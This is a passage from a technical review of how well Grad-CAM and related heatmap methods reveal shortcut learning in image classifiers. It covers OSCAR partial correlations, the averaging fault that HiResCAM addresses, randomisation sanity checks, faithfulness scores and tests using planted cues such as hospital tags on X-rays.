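4. Take each region's median rank over all test images. This gives one list of typical ranks, or rank profile, per model.
5. Use linear regression to predict the audited model's profile from the reference model's, and keep the errors. Do the same for the bias-attribute model, and correlate the two sets of errors.

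The result is called a partial correlation. If aᵣ is the error for the audited model in region r and bᵣ is the error for the bias-attribute model, it is

ρ = Σ aᵣbᵣ / √( Σ aᵣ² × Σ bᵣ² ),

where the sums run over all regions. It runs from −1 to 1, and a high value means that both models depart from the reference in the same places. One can get the same number from the three ordinary correlations between the profiles:

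ρ = (r₁₂ − r₁₃r₂₃) / √( (1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²) ),

where 1 is the audited model, 2 the bias-attribute model and 3 the reference model.

Suppose the profiles of the audited and bias-attribute models correlate at 0.8. If each correlates at 0.5 with the reference model's profile, the partial correlation is (0.8 − 0.25)/0.75 ≈ 0.73. If each correlates at 0.9 with the reference, it is (0.8 − 0.81)/0.19 ≈ −0.05. In the second case, the similarity that both models share with the reference accounts for all of their 0.8 correlation.

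Achara and colleagues tested the method on networks they had deliberately biased. The table shows the range of partial correlations across different ways of dividing the images.

| Dataset | Task | Bias attribute | ResNet-50 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | blond hair | gender | 0.96–0.97 | 0.85–0.86 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | fluid around the lungs | sex | 0.90–0.92 | 0.76–0.80 |
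| ADNI (brain scans) | Alzheimer's disease | sex | 0.89 | not tested |

These correlations are very high, but the first two datasets were an easy test. In CelebA, 9,950 of the 10,000 training images showed either a blond woman or a man who wasn't blond. Predicting blond hair was therefore almost the same task as predicting gender, so networks trained on the two tasks should have similar maps.

The more informative experiment weakened the shortcut by raising the share of bias-conflicting training images from 0.5% to 40%. Worst-group accuracy improved and the partial correlation fell, to below zero on CelebA and towards zero on CheXpert. The ordinary correlation between the audited and bias-attribute models changed much less, and hardly at all on CheXpert. This correlation is the closest equivalent to comparing a patch's map with a deployed model's side by side, and here it did not reflect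 a large change in the shortcut.

OSCAR does not solve the problem of strength. Achara and colleagues prove that the rank profiles stay the same whenever a model's values change but keep their order. Dividing every value in a map by ten keeps the order, so a weak patch and a strong one would get the same score.

The significance tests may also overstate the evidence. One test randomly shuffles the regions 10,000 times and checks how often chance produces as strong a correlation. The researchers enlarge the coarse Grad-CAM maps before dividing them into regions, so neighbouring regions contain much of the same information. Shuffling treats the regions as interchangeable, which can make a chance pattern look significant.

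### Stability when all three models are retrained

Since separately trained networks can have such different maps, the result of a three-model comparison might depend on the particular networks used. Achara and colleagues checked this on CelebA by retraining all three models with different random seeds. They describe the ordinary and partial correlations as highly stable for both ResNet-50 and InceptionV3, but plot the results without listing the values. They also repeated the comparison over 100 seeds for a vision transformer, using a different heatmap method. Stability depended on the combination of network and method. With VGG16, Grad-CAM gave less stable results than layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network layer by layer, but with MobileNetV3 Grad-CAM was more stable than LRP.

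Two differences between the experiments may explain why this seems to conflict with the BiasEnsemble maps. Lee and colleagues trained their face classifiers briefly from random weights, while Achara and colleagues started every network from ImageNet-pretrained weights. Networks with a common starting point probably have more similar features. OSCAR also uses the median over a whole test set, which removes much of the variation between images. Its stability is good evidence for the averaged comparison, but it doesn't justify comparing two networks' maps on a few photographs.

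### Testing the regions by changing the features

A partial correlation can be split into contributions from individual regions, which shows where the audited and bias-attribute models agree. Achara and colleagues used these contributions to change the audited model's feature maps just before the final averaging. They strengthened regions linked to the task and weakened regions linked to the bias attribute, in some cases enough to reverse a region's effect. As a control, they repeated the test with ten maps that put the contributions in the wrong places. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

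| Network and dataset | Unchanged | Correct regions | Misplaced regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% ± 19.8 |
| InceptionV3, CelebA | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% ± 10.9 |
| ResNet-50, CheXpert | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% ± 15.0 |
| InceptionV3, CheXpert | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% ± 11.5 |

For ResNet-50 on CelebA, this is strong evidence that the comparison found regions that matter to the output. The other results are weaker evidence. InceptionV3 gained 21 points on CelebA, but it also gained an average of ten with misplaced maps, and the effects on CheXpert were small. The researchers chose the settings on three quarters of the test images and measured accuracy on the remaining quarter, rotating the quarters. This avoids testing on the images used for tuning, but the tuning still required group labels.

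The experiment can't show whether worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose because the network relied less on the face, relied more on the hair, or did both.

*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* extends the method to individual images. It calculates a partial correlation for each image, then clusters images with similar patterns of shortcut and task regions. Its main results use LRP maps instead of Grad-CAM. To test the regions, it masks 32 cells of a 16 by 16 grid, choosing either the cells that contribute most to the shortcut comparison, those that contribute most to the equivalent comparison with the reference model ("task cells"), or random cells. The masks are taken from the clusters' average patterns. The table shows how each mask changed ResNet-50's accuracy gap between the best and worst groups, in percentage points.

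| Dataset | Gap before masking | Shortcut cells masked | Task cells masked | Random cells masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 24.2 | +1.7 | +58.8 | +35.1 |
| CelebA | 27.6 | +1.2 | +42.2 | +10.9 |
| CheXpert | 41.4 | −5.9 | +5.4 | −5.7 |

The task cells clearly mattered. On Waterbirds, masking them reduced overall accuracy by 26.5 points, compared with 8.7 for random cells. The evidence that the shortcut cells mattered is much weaker. If the network relied on the background in those cells, masking them should have narrowed the gap, but on Waterbirds and CelebA it widened slightly. On CheXpert it narrowed by about as much as with random masking.

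The paper calls the masking tests inconclusive. They do not confirm that the cells shared by the audited and bias-attribute models were the source of the bias. The shortcut maps could still be right, because a mask over an eighth of the image leaves plenty of water or forest visible, and masked images look unlike anything in the training set.

Changing the networks' internal features worked better. Weakening shortcut regions while strengthening task regions narrowed the gap on Waterbirds by 5.4 points for ResNet-50 and 9.7 points for a vision transformer. Repeating the procedure on the transformer for five steps, with new maps at each step, narrowed the gap by 17.7 points in total. Weakening randomly shuffled regions instead widened the gap by 0.9 points for ResNet-50 and 7.1 points for the transformer. But this control did not strengthen any task regions, so it can't show how much of the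 improvement came from finding the shortcut.

A bright cell in a contribution map can mark a region that both models largely ignore, because a region counts towards agreement when both models rank it lower than the reference predicts, as well as when both rank it higher.

The method also depends on having a good reference model. On Waterbirds, the ResNet-50 reference had a gap of 3 points, against 24 for the audited model. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several medical centres, the reference had a gap of 28 points and the audited model 40. That reference probably used much of the same shortcut, so removing what the two models' maps had in common could have removed evidence of it. Comparing fixed grid cells works best when images are aligned, as cropped faces are. UrbanCars should suit the method fairly well, since its cars and objects have fixed positions.

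### Similarity to a balanced model as a sign of health

OSCAR subtracts the part of a map that resembles the reference model's. Another approach is to study this resemblance itself. In *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied datasets where a few classes have many training images and most have few. They suspected that networks rely more on shortcuts for rare classes. For instance, if the only speedboats in the training set are on the ocean, the water is an easy cue.

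In one study, researchers trained one network on the full CIFAR-100 dataset, which has the same number of images in each class, and another on an unbalanced version. For each test image, they computed both networks' class activation maps for the true class, divided each map by its total, and measured the cosine similarity between them. This is 1 if the maps have the same pattern and 0 if they have no bright cells in common. Similarity was high for common classes and much lower for rare ones. The researchers took high similarity as a sign of low shortcut use, and low similarity as a sign that the network trained on unbalanced data might be using other cues.

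This comparison is a reasonable way to find classes that deserve a closer look, but it doesn't measure shortcut use. A network trained on few examples of a class may have learned it badly, which would also change the map. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that low similarity can come from confusion between classes, random variation in training, or different but equally good solutions. They add that the balanced network's map is not ground truth, that coarse maps can hide differences, and that the two networks need comparable training. The BiasEnsemble results suggest using the similarity between two balanced networks with different starting weights as a baseline. If that similarity is also low for some classes, a low score for the unbalanced network on those classes is little evidence that it uses a shortcut.

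High similarity between the maps can also be misleading, because both networks may use the same shortcut. Giving every class the same number of images does not vary the backgrounds within a class, so the speedboat photographs in a balanced dataset could still all show boats on water.

Wan and colleagues also designed a training method that pulls the maps of rare classes towards those of similar common classes. Added to an existing method, it raised accuracy on an unbalanced version of ImageNet from 54.7% to 56.0%, and by 2.7 points on the rarest classes. A fixed map that was bright in the centre made performance worse, so the benefit did not come just from favouring the middle of the image. They prove that their training objective moves brightness out of the shortcut region if the common classes' maps have less brightness there. But they define shortcut reliance as the share of the map's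 brightness in that region, so the proof does not establish whether the network's output depends less on the background.

### Controls for a patch comparison

Anyone using maps as evidence that a patch has captured a deployed model's shortcut could compare them with other networks' maps. The table lists three useful controls.

| Control | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| An untrained network with the patch's architecture | How much of the match comes from the architecture and the layout of the images |
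| A patch for another bias | Whether the match is specific to the bias attribute the patch was meant to learn |
| A patch trained from an unbiased model | Whether the patch's map depends on the deployed model having a shortcut at all |

The untrained network gives a minimum that the patch should clearly exceed. If the patch started from ImageNet weights, a network with those weights and a new last layer should be a second baseline, because that network already responds to objects and scenery.

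A patch for another bias is most useful when the deployed model has only one shortcut. In a version of UrbanCars where only the background predicts car type, a background patch should match the deployed model's map better than an object patch. In the ordinary version, the deployed model uses both cues, so each patch may match part of its map.

The patch from an unbiased model is the most demanding control. It requires training a classifier on balanced data, estimating its biased response with the same averaging procedure, and training a patch on those estimates. Because the classifier has little or no background bias, the estimates should be close to even odds and the patch should have almost nothing to learn. The patch's raw map should be faint, but rescaling would brighten any remaining pattern. If the rescaled map also covered the background, a bright background in the original patch's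 map would not be evidence that the original patch had copied anything.

These comparisons need a numerical score and repeated training runs, as do comparisons of maps from before and after debiasing. With a suitable reference model, one could also replace OSCAR's bias-attribute model with the patch and calculate the partial correlation. A high value would show that the patch and the deployed model differ from the reference in the same places, but not that they respond to the same feature or with the same strength.

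Measuring strength requires comparing outputs, and bias-conflicting images are best for this. When an urban car is on an urban background, a correct patch and one that has mistakenly learned to recognise cars will both favour "urban". When a country car is on an urban background, the correct patch will still favour "urban", but the mistaken one will favour "country". The car and background conflict in half the images in the balanced UrbanCars test set.

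Comparing the patch's output with freshly averaged estimates of the biased response is therefore most informative on these images. The comparison should report the typical size of the error in log-odds as well as the correlation, because a patch with a tenth of the required strength could correlate perfectly with the biased response and still leave most of the bias in place.

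## When the map highlights what the network does not use

The comparisons so far assume that the network used whatever Grad-CAM highlights. This can be false because Grad-CAM gives each channel one weight for the whole image, even if the rest of the network uses that channel in only one place. The last layer of ResNets avoids this problem but still has other errors.

### One weight for a whole channel

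Suppose a channel responds to curved edges. Its 2 by 2 feature map has a value of 2 at the top left, over a bird's neck, and 2 at the bottom right, over a wave. The head, meaning the layers between the feature maps and the class scores, uses only the top left value and multiplies it by 4 to get the "waterbird" score. The score is 8, and erasing the wave would not change it.

The gradient is 4 at the top left and 0 in the other three cells, so Grad-CAM's weight for the channel is 4/4 = 1. The map is 2 on the neck and 2 on the wave, and a reader would wrongly conclude that half of the evidence comes from the water. The map would be the same if the head used only the wave, in which case the reader would wrongly attribute half of the evidence to the bird.

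Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this fault and proposed HiResCAM, which leaves out the averaging:

Hᶜ = ReLU( Σₖ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏ ⊙ Aᵏ ),

where ⊙ means cell-by-cell multiplication. In the example, this gives 4 × 2 = 8 on the neck and 0 × 2 = 0 on the wave. The table shows both maps, before the ReLU, for this head and three others.

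| Head's weights on neck and wave | Score | Grad-CAM: neck, wave | HiResCAM: neck, wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 8 | 2, 2 | 8, 0 |
| 4 and −2 | 4 | 1, 1 | 8, −4 |
| 4 and −4 | 0 | 0, 0 | 8, −8 |
| 1 and 1 (the channel's average times 4) | 4 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Because Grad-CAM averages gradients, its map can show a shortcut that the network doesn't use or miss one that it does. In the second row, the wave lowers the score by 4, but Grad-CAM highlights it as evidence for the class. In the third row, the gradients cancel and the map is blank, although erasing either the neck or the wave would change the score by 8.

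If the head is a single linear layer, HiResCAM is guaranteed to compute each feature value's exact contribution to the score. The score is then a constant plus the sum of all the feature values, each multiplied by its own weight. HiResCAM multiplies each value by its gradient, which in this case is that weight, so its products are the terms of the sum. With more layers in the head, a gradient describes only the effect of small changes, and Draelos and Carin claim no guarantee for either HiResCAM or Grad-CAM.

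They also compared the methods on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with 20 object classes, using variants of two standard networks with a single linear layer as the head. Crowd workers looked at 250 pairs of maps from one of the networks, and for most classes they judged Grad-CAM's bright areas to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with the object outlines (31.8% against 29.1%). But for these networks, HiResCAM's maps are proven to be the accurate ones, so Grad-CAM's averaging can make a classifier appear to rely on the object more than it does.

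Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradient across the map, which keeps only the part that is the same in every cell. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) prove in *SVD-Fusion CAM* that this part can never capture more of the gradient than the best single spatial pattern shared by all channels. On real images, that best pattern captured only 30–35% of the gradient, measured by its squared size, so averaging discarded most of it.

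### A network with a blocked strip

Taimeskhanov and colleagues studied networks in which part of the image provably can't affect the output. Their theorem concerns an untrained network with one convolutional layer and one linear layer. The linear layer's weights for the lower half of the feature maps are zero, and the other weights are random. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image isn't completely black, including places where the linear layer's weights are zero.

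The theorem is weaker than it sounds because its positive average comes largely from the ReLU. Before the ReLU, the random weights make positive and negative values equally likely at each location. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which makes the average positive. The theorem therefore shows that the map highlights an ignored location about half the time in an untrained network, and it does not cover trained networks.

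For a more realistic test, Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a variant of VGG-16 on ImageNet. Its last feature maps have 14 rows, and the researchers permanently set the head's weights for the bottom nine to zero. Tracing the other five rows back through the convolutions shows that they depend only on the top 170 of the image's 224 pixel rows. The remaining 54 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, have no influence on the output. The network was still a reasonable classifier, with 66.5% accuracy compared with 71.5% for a version without the zeroed weights.

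The researchers then made two test sets, each with one image per class for 100 animal classes. In the first, the top 170 pixel rows of each image came from one photograph and the bottom 54 from another photograph of the same class. For the second, they used an image generator to create pictures of one animal stacked on top of another of the same kind, and cropped them so that one animal was mostly in the blocked strip.

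Their measure squares every value in the map, adds up the squares in the blocked strip and takes the square root, then divides the result by the same quantity for the whole map. A correct map would score zero.

| Method | Combined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% ± 13.4 | 21.6% ± 11.6 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% ± 10.3 | 18.5% ± 10.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% ± 8.1 | 28.5% ± 7.9 |
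| HiResCAM | 0% | 0% |

A map that was equally bright everywhere would score 49%, the square root of 0.24, so these percentages are not shares of the map's brightness. Grad-CAM's maps were therefore much dimmer in the blocked strip than elsewhere. The test was also deliberately hard, since the strip usually contained an animal of the predicted class. Even so, it shows that Grad-CAM can highlight a region that cannot affect the output of a trained, fairly accurate network.

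HiResCAM has the opposite problem. Its maps were always blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only 24% had no influence on the prediction. More than a third of the image could therefore affect the prediction without ever being highlighted. HiResCAM correctly showed which cells of the feature maps the head used, but the lowest of these cells draw on pixels up to 90 rows below their own squares, and the map does not show this. If a bird were at the top of the picture and the water below it affected the prediction, HiResCAM could leave the water dark.

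### Why the averaging fault disappears in ResNets

In the last row of the table of heads, the head averages the channel and multiplies the result by 4. As in the first worked example, this makes all the gradients within the channel equal, so averaging them changes nothing. Both methods give 2 on the neck and 2 on the wave, which is correct because the score now depends equally on both. Draelos and Carin point out that ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets all have this structure. The gradient of the class probability is also the same in every cell of a channel, because the probability depends on the feature maps only through the channel averages.

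The averaging fault therefore does not undermine the maps that Zhang and colleagues drew for their patch models, which were ResNets, provided the maps were drawn from the last layer. It could have affected the doctor and nurse maps, because VGG-16's head has several layers, with separate weights for separate locations.

For Grad-CAM and HiResCAM to agree, the mapped layer has to feed the global average pooling directly. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used EfficientNets, which also end in pooling and a linear layer, but they mapped the values before the last activation function. That function passes back different gradients in different cells, so the two methods disagreed. In brain scans, the median Grad-CAM map put 1.65 times as much brightness on the tumour as an even map would, and the median HiResCAM map put 2.02 times as much. The same disagreement can arise in a ResNet if someone attaches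 Grad-CAM to the last convolution inside the final block instead of the block's output, because a ReLU lies between them. Readers can't rule this out if a paper says only that it mapped "the last convolutional layer".

### Wide cells and small targets

Even in a ResNet, a map cell over the bird's feet can carry evidence from the water around them. HiResCAM doesn't solve this because it gives the same map as Grad-CAM there.

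The brightest point on a map can also miss a small cue. When software enlarges a map by interpolation, the brightest point always lies at the centre of a cell. A target smaller than a cell may not contain a cell centre, and then the brightest point can't fall on it, however strongly the network relies on it. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues argue that a target needs to span about two cells in each direction, or four in total, for its position on the grid not to matter.

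In their brain scans, for example, pituitary tumours covered an average of 0.9 of a cell on an 8 by 8 grid, and Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside the tumour in 1.3% of images. For meningiomas, which covered about three cells, it did so in 46.9%. Size is not the only factor, since gliomas covered 2.5 cells but contained the brightest point in only 9.4% of images. The researchers suggest that the classifier may use changes in the tissue around a glioma, in which case a faithful map should be bright outside the tumour's outline. Their own version of the last-layer map had its brightest point inside pituitary tumours in 7.3% of images, and combining it with a map from a 30 by 30 grid raised this to 27.7%.

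Many shortcuts are small relative to the grid of a Grad-CAM map. The object in UrbanCars covers at most about three cells of a ResNet's 7 by 7 grid, and a metal token on an X-ray could be smaller than one cell. If the map's brightest point misses such a cue, that is little evidence that the network ignores the cue.

### Evidence against the class

The ReLU, which Cai describes as a heuristic, hides any region that lowers the class score. A network that still responds to the background can therefore look the same as one that does not.

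The table reuses the bird and water channels from the first worked example. The "waterbird" weight on the bird channel stays at 1, and only the weight on the water channel changes.

| Weight on the water channel | Score | Score without the water | Published map: bird, water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.67, 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1, 0 |

The second and third networks have identical published maps, although the second ignores the water and the third counts it as evidence against a waterbird. A repair could produce the third network by overshooting, for example by giving too much weight to training images of landbirds over water. The "waterbird" map would then make the repair look perfectly successful, even though removing the water would double the waterbird score.

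*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that inputs contained negative evidence in the tasks it tested. If all the channels that respond to an image have negative weights, every cell of the map is negative and the ReLU leaves it blank. *Understanding Character Recognition using Visual Explanations Derived from the Human Visual System* (2021) describes a few images for which Grad-CAM produced no map for this reason. The output can therefore depend on parts of the image even when the map is blank.

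The remedy is to show the map before the ReLU, with different colours for positive and negative values. Another option is to draw two maps, as Omae and Takahashi do in their extension of Grad-CAM, with one for the regions that raise a quantity inside the network and another for those that lower it.

### The randomisation tests

Some heatmaps have little to do with what the network has learned. An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network, yet its output can look convincingly like an explanation. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) designed two tests to identify methods that produce such heatmaps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

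The first test replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the image, and compares the maps before and after. The second test trains a new network on shuffled labels. This network can memorise its training images but does no better than guessing on new ones, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the real labels. The researchers ran the weight test on a large ImageNet classifier, and both tests on smaller networks trained on digits and pictures of clothing.

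Grad-CAM passed because its maps changed when the weights were random and became more disconnected when the labels were random. Guided Backpropagation, which follows only positive influences back to the pixels, failed because its maps barely changed as the weights became random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the two methods' maps, also failed. By one measure of structural similarity, however, Grad-CAM's maps for the ImageNet classifier stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two failing methods.

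Passing the randomisation tests shows that a map depends on the trained weights and the labels, but not that the network uses the bright areas. Grad-CAM's maps of the network with the blocked strip prove that the highlighted areas and the areas the network uses can differ. Randomising the weights also destroys everything the network has learned, whereas a repair may only reduce the influence of a few channels, so a method can respond to randomisation and still miss a repair. Adebayo and colleagues present the tests as a way to rule methods out.

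Failing the weight test is not conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the images. Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version of the test with tasks such as recognising either the digit or the shape in an image that contained both.

In more recent tests, Grad-CAM still does better than some of its relatives. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues randomised only the final classification layer of their brain scan network and measured the absolute rank correlation between the maps from before and after. It was 0.33 for Grad-CAM and 0.27 for HiResCAM, but 0.68 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.92 for LayerCAM. Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM set negative gradients to zero before adding up the channels. This probably explains part of the difference, because without negative weights the channels can't cancel each other out, and the map mostly shows where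 the features are active. Cai argues for applying the ReLU only after the addition, as Grad-CAM and HiResCAM do.

*AgroVisNet* (2026) reports a similar result for a leaf-disease classifier, whose Grad-CAM maps became almost uniform after its last layers were randomised. Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, also found almost no similarity between Grad-CAM maps before and after randomisation. They did not treat this as evidence for Grad-CAM, because they consider the standard scores for this test unsuitable for gradient-based methods.

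### Measurements of faithfulness from 2025 and 2026

Deletion and insertion scores test how a map ranks the parts of an image. Deletion removes the brightest parts first and records how the class probability falls. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the brightest parts first. Each score is the average probability over all the steps, so a faithful map should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

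*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) used these scores on a hand-sign classifier, and Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used them on brain scans and PASCAL VOC photographs. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested a transformer that classifies breast scans. A dash means the comparison is missing.

| Classifier | Score | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM | Random order |
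|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand signs | deletion | 0.081 | – | 0.211 |
| Hand signs | insertion | 0.888 | – | 0.605 |
| Brain scans | deletion | 0.465 | 0.442 | – |
| Brain scans | insertion | 0.823 | 0.840 | – |
| Photographs | deletion | 0.361 | 0.341 | – |
| Photographs | insertion | 0.837 | 0.854 | – |
| Breast scans | deletion | 0.336 | 0.417 | 0.512 |
| Breast scans | insertion | 0.637 | 0.583 | 0.505 |

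Grad-CAM clearly beat a random order in both studies that included one, so its bright areas contained evidence that mattered. HiResCAM was slightly better than Grad-CAM on the convolutional networks but clearly worse on the transformer. HiResCAM's proof does not cover that transformer, which processes each slice of the scan separately and then combines the slices with further attention layers. The proof is a reason to choose HiResCAM only for the networks it covers.

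The breast scan results also depended on how the researchers removed parts of the image. For the scores in the table, they excluded patches from the transformer's attention calculation. When they painted the patches black instead, Grad-CAM had a deletion score of 0.347 and the random order had 0.355, a difference within the margin of error. Black patches are so unlike anything in the training data that they may disrupt the network wherever they appear. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to more accurate classifiers.

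Sharper maps are not necessarily more faithful. In the sign language study, Grad-CAM++ produced compact maps around the fingers, while Grad-CAM's maps covered the whole hand and some of its surroundings. The broader maps scored better, apparently because the network used the whole hand. A debiasing paper that treats a more compact bright area as an improvement could therefore be favoring the less accurate map.

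The choice of layer also matters. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* tested versions of several heatmap methods that are guaranteed to stay stable under small changes to the image. With the methods applied at the input of a ResNet-18, removing the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest reduced the network's confidence less than removing those ranked highest by any other method. At the final layer, where most people use Grad-CAM, removing the top-ranked pixels changed the prediction at the first removal step for most methods.

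More accurate classifiers do not reliably have more faithful Grad-CAM maps. Göller and colleagues trained VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-tiny networks on parts of ImageNet and saved them at ten stages of training, with accuracies from about 10% to 80%. They measured how well the values in a map predicted the effect of removing the corresponding parts of the image, and found no consistent relationship between this measure and accuracy in any of the three architectures. The maps became more concentrated as training progressed, strongly in VGG-16 and moderately in ResNet-50. If a debiased model has trained for longer than the original, its map may look more focused for that reason alone, so the two should be compared at similar stages of training.

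## Tests on models with a known shortcut

Faithfulness scores and randomisation tests can't show whether a map would reveal a shortcut if nobody knows which shortcuts the network has learned. Some researchers therefore create a known shortcut by adding an artificial cue, such as a hospital tag, to the training images of one class. They train one network that relies on the cue and another that does not, then check whether the maps can be used to distinguish the two. In these tests, maps have highlighted cues that a network did not use and failed to highlight cues without a clear outline. Most of the studies used heatmap methods other than Grad-CAM, and the few results for Grad-CAM are mixed.

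### Planting a cue and checking that the network uses it

A full test covers four combinations of network and image.

| | Image contains the cue | Image lacks the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Network that uses the cue | Map should highlight the cue | No cue to highlight |
| Network that does not use it | Map should not highlight the cue | No cue to highlight |

A successfully debiased model belongs in the bottom row. A method that highlights the cue for both networks will make a successful repair look like a failure, and one that highlights it for neither will miss a failed repair.

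Planting a cue does not guarantee that the network will use it, so researchers have to check. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) took images that lacked the cue and that a network had assigned to other classes, added the cue, and counted how often the prediction switched to the class whose training images had contained it. They classed a network as relying on the cue if it switched more than 85% of the time, and required a normal network to switch less than 10% of the time for every cue and class. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* trained a network on birds shown only against the sky and dogs shown only against a bamboo forest, then tested it on the backgrounds alone, which it classified with 97% accuracy.

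### False alarms on a hospital tag

Adebayo and colleagues used three tasks: sorting hand X-rays into five age groups, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognising ten dog breeds. Their cues were a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, they added the tag only to the pre-puberty group. They trained small convolutional networks and ResNet-50s, with five training runs for each condition.

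They tested four heatmap methods, but not Grad-CAM. The four were the plain gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel and three methods that modify it (SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation). They compared maps using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. As a rule of thumb, they call 0.2 to 0.4 weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The table gives the results for the plain gradient. The "ideal map" is bright only on the cue, and a dash means the comparison is missing.

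| Maps compared | Hands, tag | Dogs, tag | Hands, blur | Dogs, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network using the cue, and ideal map | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Normal network, and ideal map | 0.56 | 0.76 | – | – |
| Both networks, images with the cue | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Both networks, images without the cue | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the network relied on it. On the dog pictures, the normal network's map was slightly closer to the ideal map than the tag-using network's map was. The other three methods ranked the two networks correctly on this task, but only by 0.02 to 0.07. A bright tag in such a map would therefore be poor evidence that a repair had failed.

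Structural similarity may exaggerate the false alarms, because two maps also score higher when they are dark in the same places, and the ideal map for a small tag is dark almost everywhere. But this would inflate the scores for correct detection too. Grad-CAM can give false alarms too, since it highlighted a strip of the image that could not affect the output in the experiment by Taimeskhanov and colleagues.

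The bottom row simulates someone who doesn't know about the tag and sees only ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this person to the tag. The scores alone don't establish that, because 0.37 is weak similarity on their scale, so the two networks' maps did differ. To know whether 0.37 is unusually low, we would need the similarity between two normal networks from separate training runs. The conclusion is still plausible, because someone checking a deployed model usually has no normal network for comparison, and a difference between the maps would not identify the tag as the cause.

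They also tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but only when the user thought to test for them. It was less reliable at detecting the blur, even when the user tested for it.

### Why a blurred background can stay dark

All four heatmap methods did badly on the blur. Across the three tasks, their maps scored 0.13 to 0.35 for similarity to the ideal map, compared with 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag. The blur was confined to the background and the networks demonstrably relied on it, but it had no outline and added no object to the picture.

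Grad-CAM could miss the blur too, because it multiplies each channel's weight by the channel's value. If a network recognises blur by the absence of fine detail, the channel that responds to fine detail may be zero where the image is blurred, which makes the product zero. Suppose one channel responds to a hand, with a value of 4 in one cell of a 2 by 2 grid, and another responds to fine detail in the background, with a value of 4 in a different cell. For "pre-puberty", the hand channel has a weight of 1 and the fine-detail channel has a weight of −1.

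| Image | Score | Map before the ReLU: hand, background | Published map: hand, background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp background | 0 | 1, −1 | 1, 0 |
| Blurred background | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

Blurring the background raises the score from 0 to 1, but the published map doesn't change. Even the map before the ReLU shows nothing on the background of the blurred image. A dark background can therefore appear whether the network ignores the blur or depends on it. A network could instead learn a channel that responds to smooth areas, and then Grad-CAM would highlight the blur.

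### Chest X-rays, with Grad-CAM included

*Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023) includes Grad-CAM in its tests. The researchers trained networks to detect enlarged hearts in chest X-rays and planted one of three cues in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training images. The cues were a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, and a slanted shape that hid part of the lower image. They measured detection of the cue only on test images where adding it changed the diagnosis, so it was certain that the network relied on the cue in every image they scored.

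Their first measure was the share of the cue's pixels among the brightest 10% of the map. The second was the correlation between an image's maps with and without the cue, which should be low because the prediction had changed. They report that the two gradient-based methods, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, performed poorly. Guided Backpropagation gave the cue a similar score whether or not the network had learned to use it. Grad-CAM may have performed poorly partly because its grid is coarse, so a thin line fills only a fraction of each cell it crosses.

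SHAP and Attri-Net did well. SHAP estimates how much each region of an image contributes by hiding different combinations of regions and measuring how the output changes. It was extremely good at finding the tag but struggled with the vertical lines, probably because a long line, unlike a small tag, doesn't fit inside one of its regions. Attri-Net is a classifier that draws a map for each disease and bases its prediction on those maps. It had the best overall balance and was the only method to show the lines in a way people could interpret. Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP for checking a network that has already been trained, such as a ResNet.

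*Attri-Net* (2024) uses this classifier to test a repair. The researchers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to X-rays of enlarged hearts, and it was clearly legible in the map that summarises the features the classifier uses to detect that condition. The text was also faintly visible in the map for edema, which they had not tagged, possibly because the two conditions often occur together. After they retrained the classifier with guidance about which image regions to use, the text disappeared from the summary map. This is better evidence than a similar change in a Grad-CAM map would be, because Attri-Net's predictions depend on its maps.

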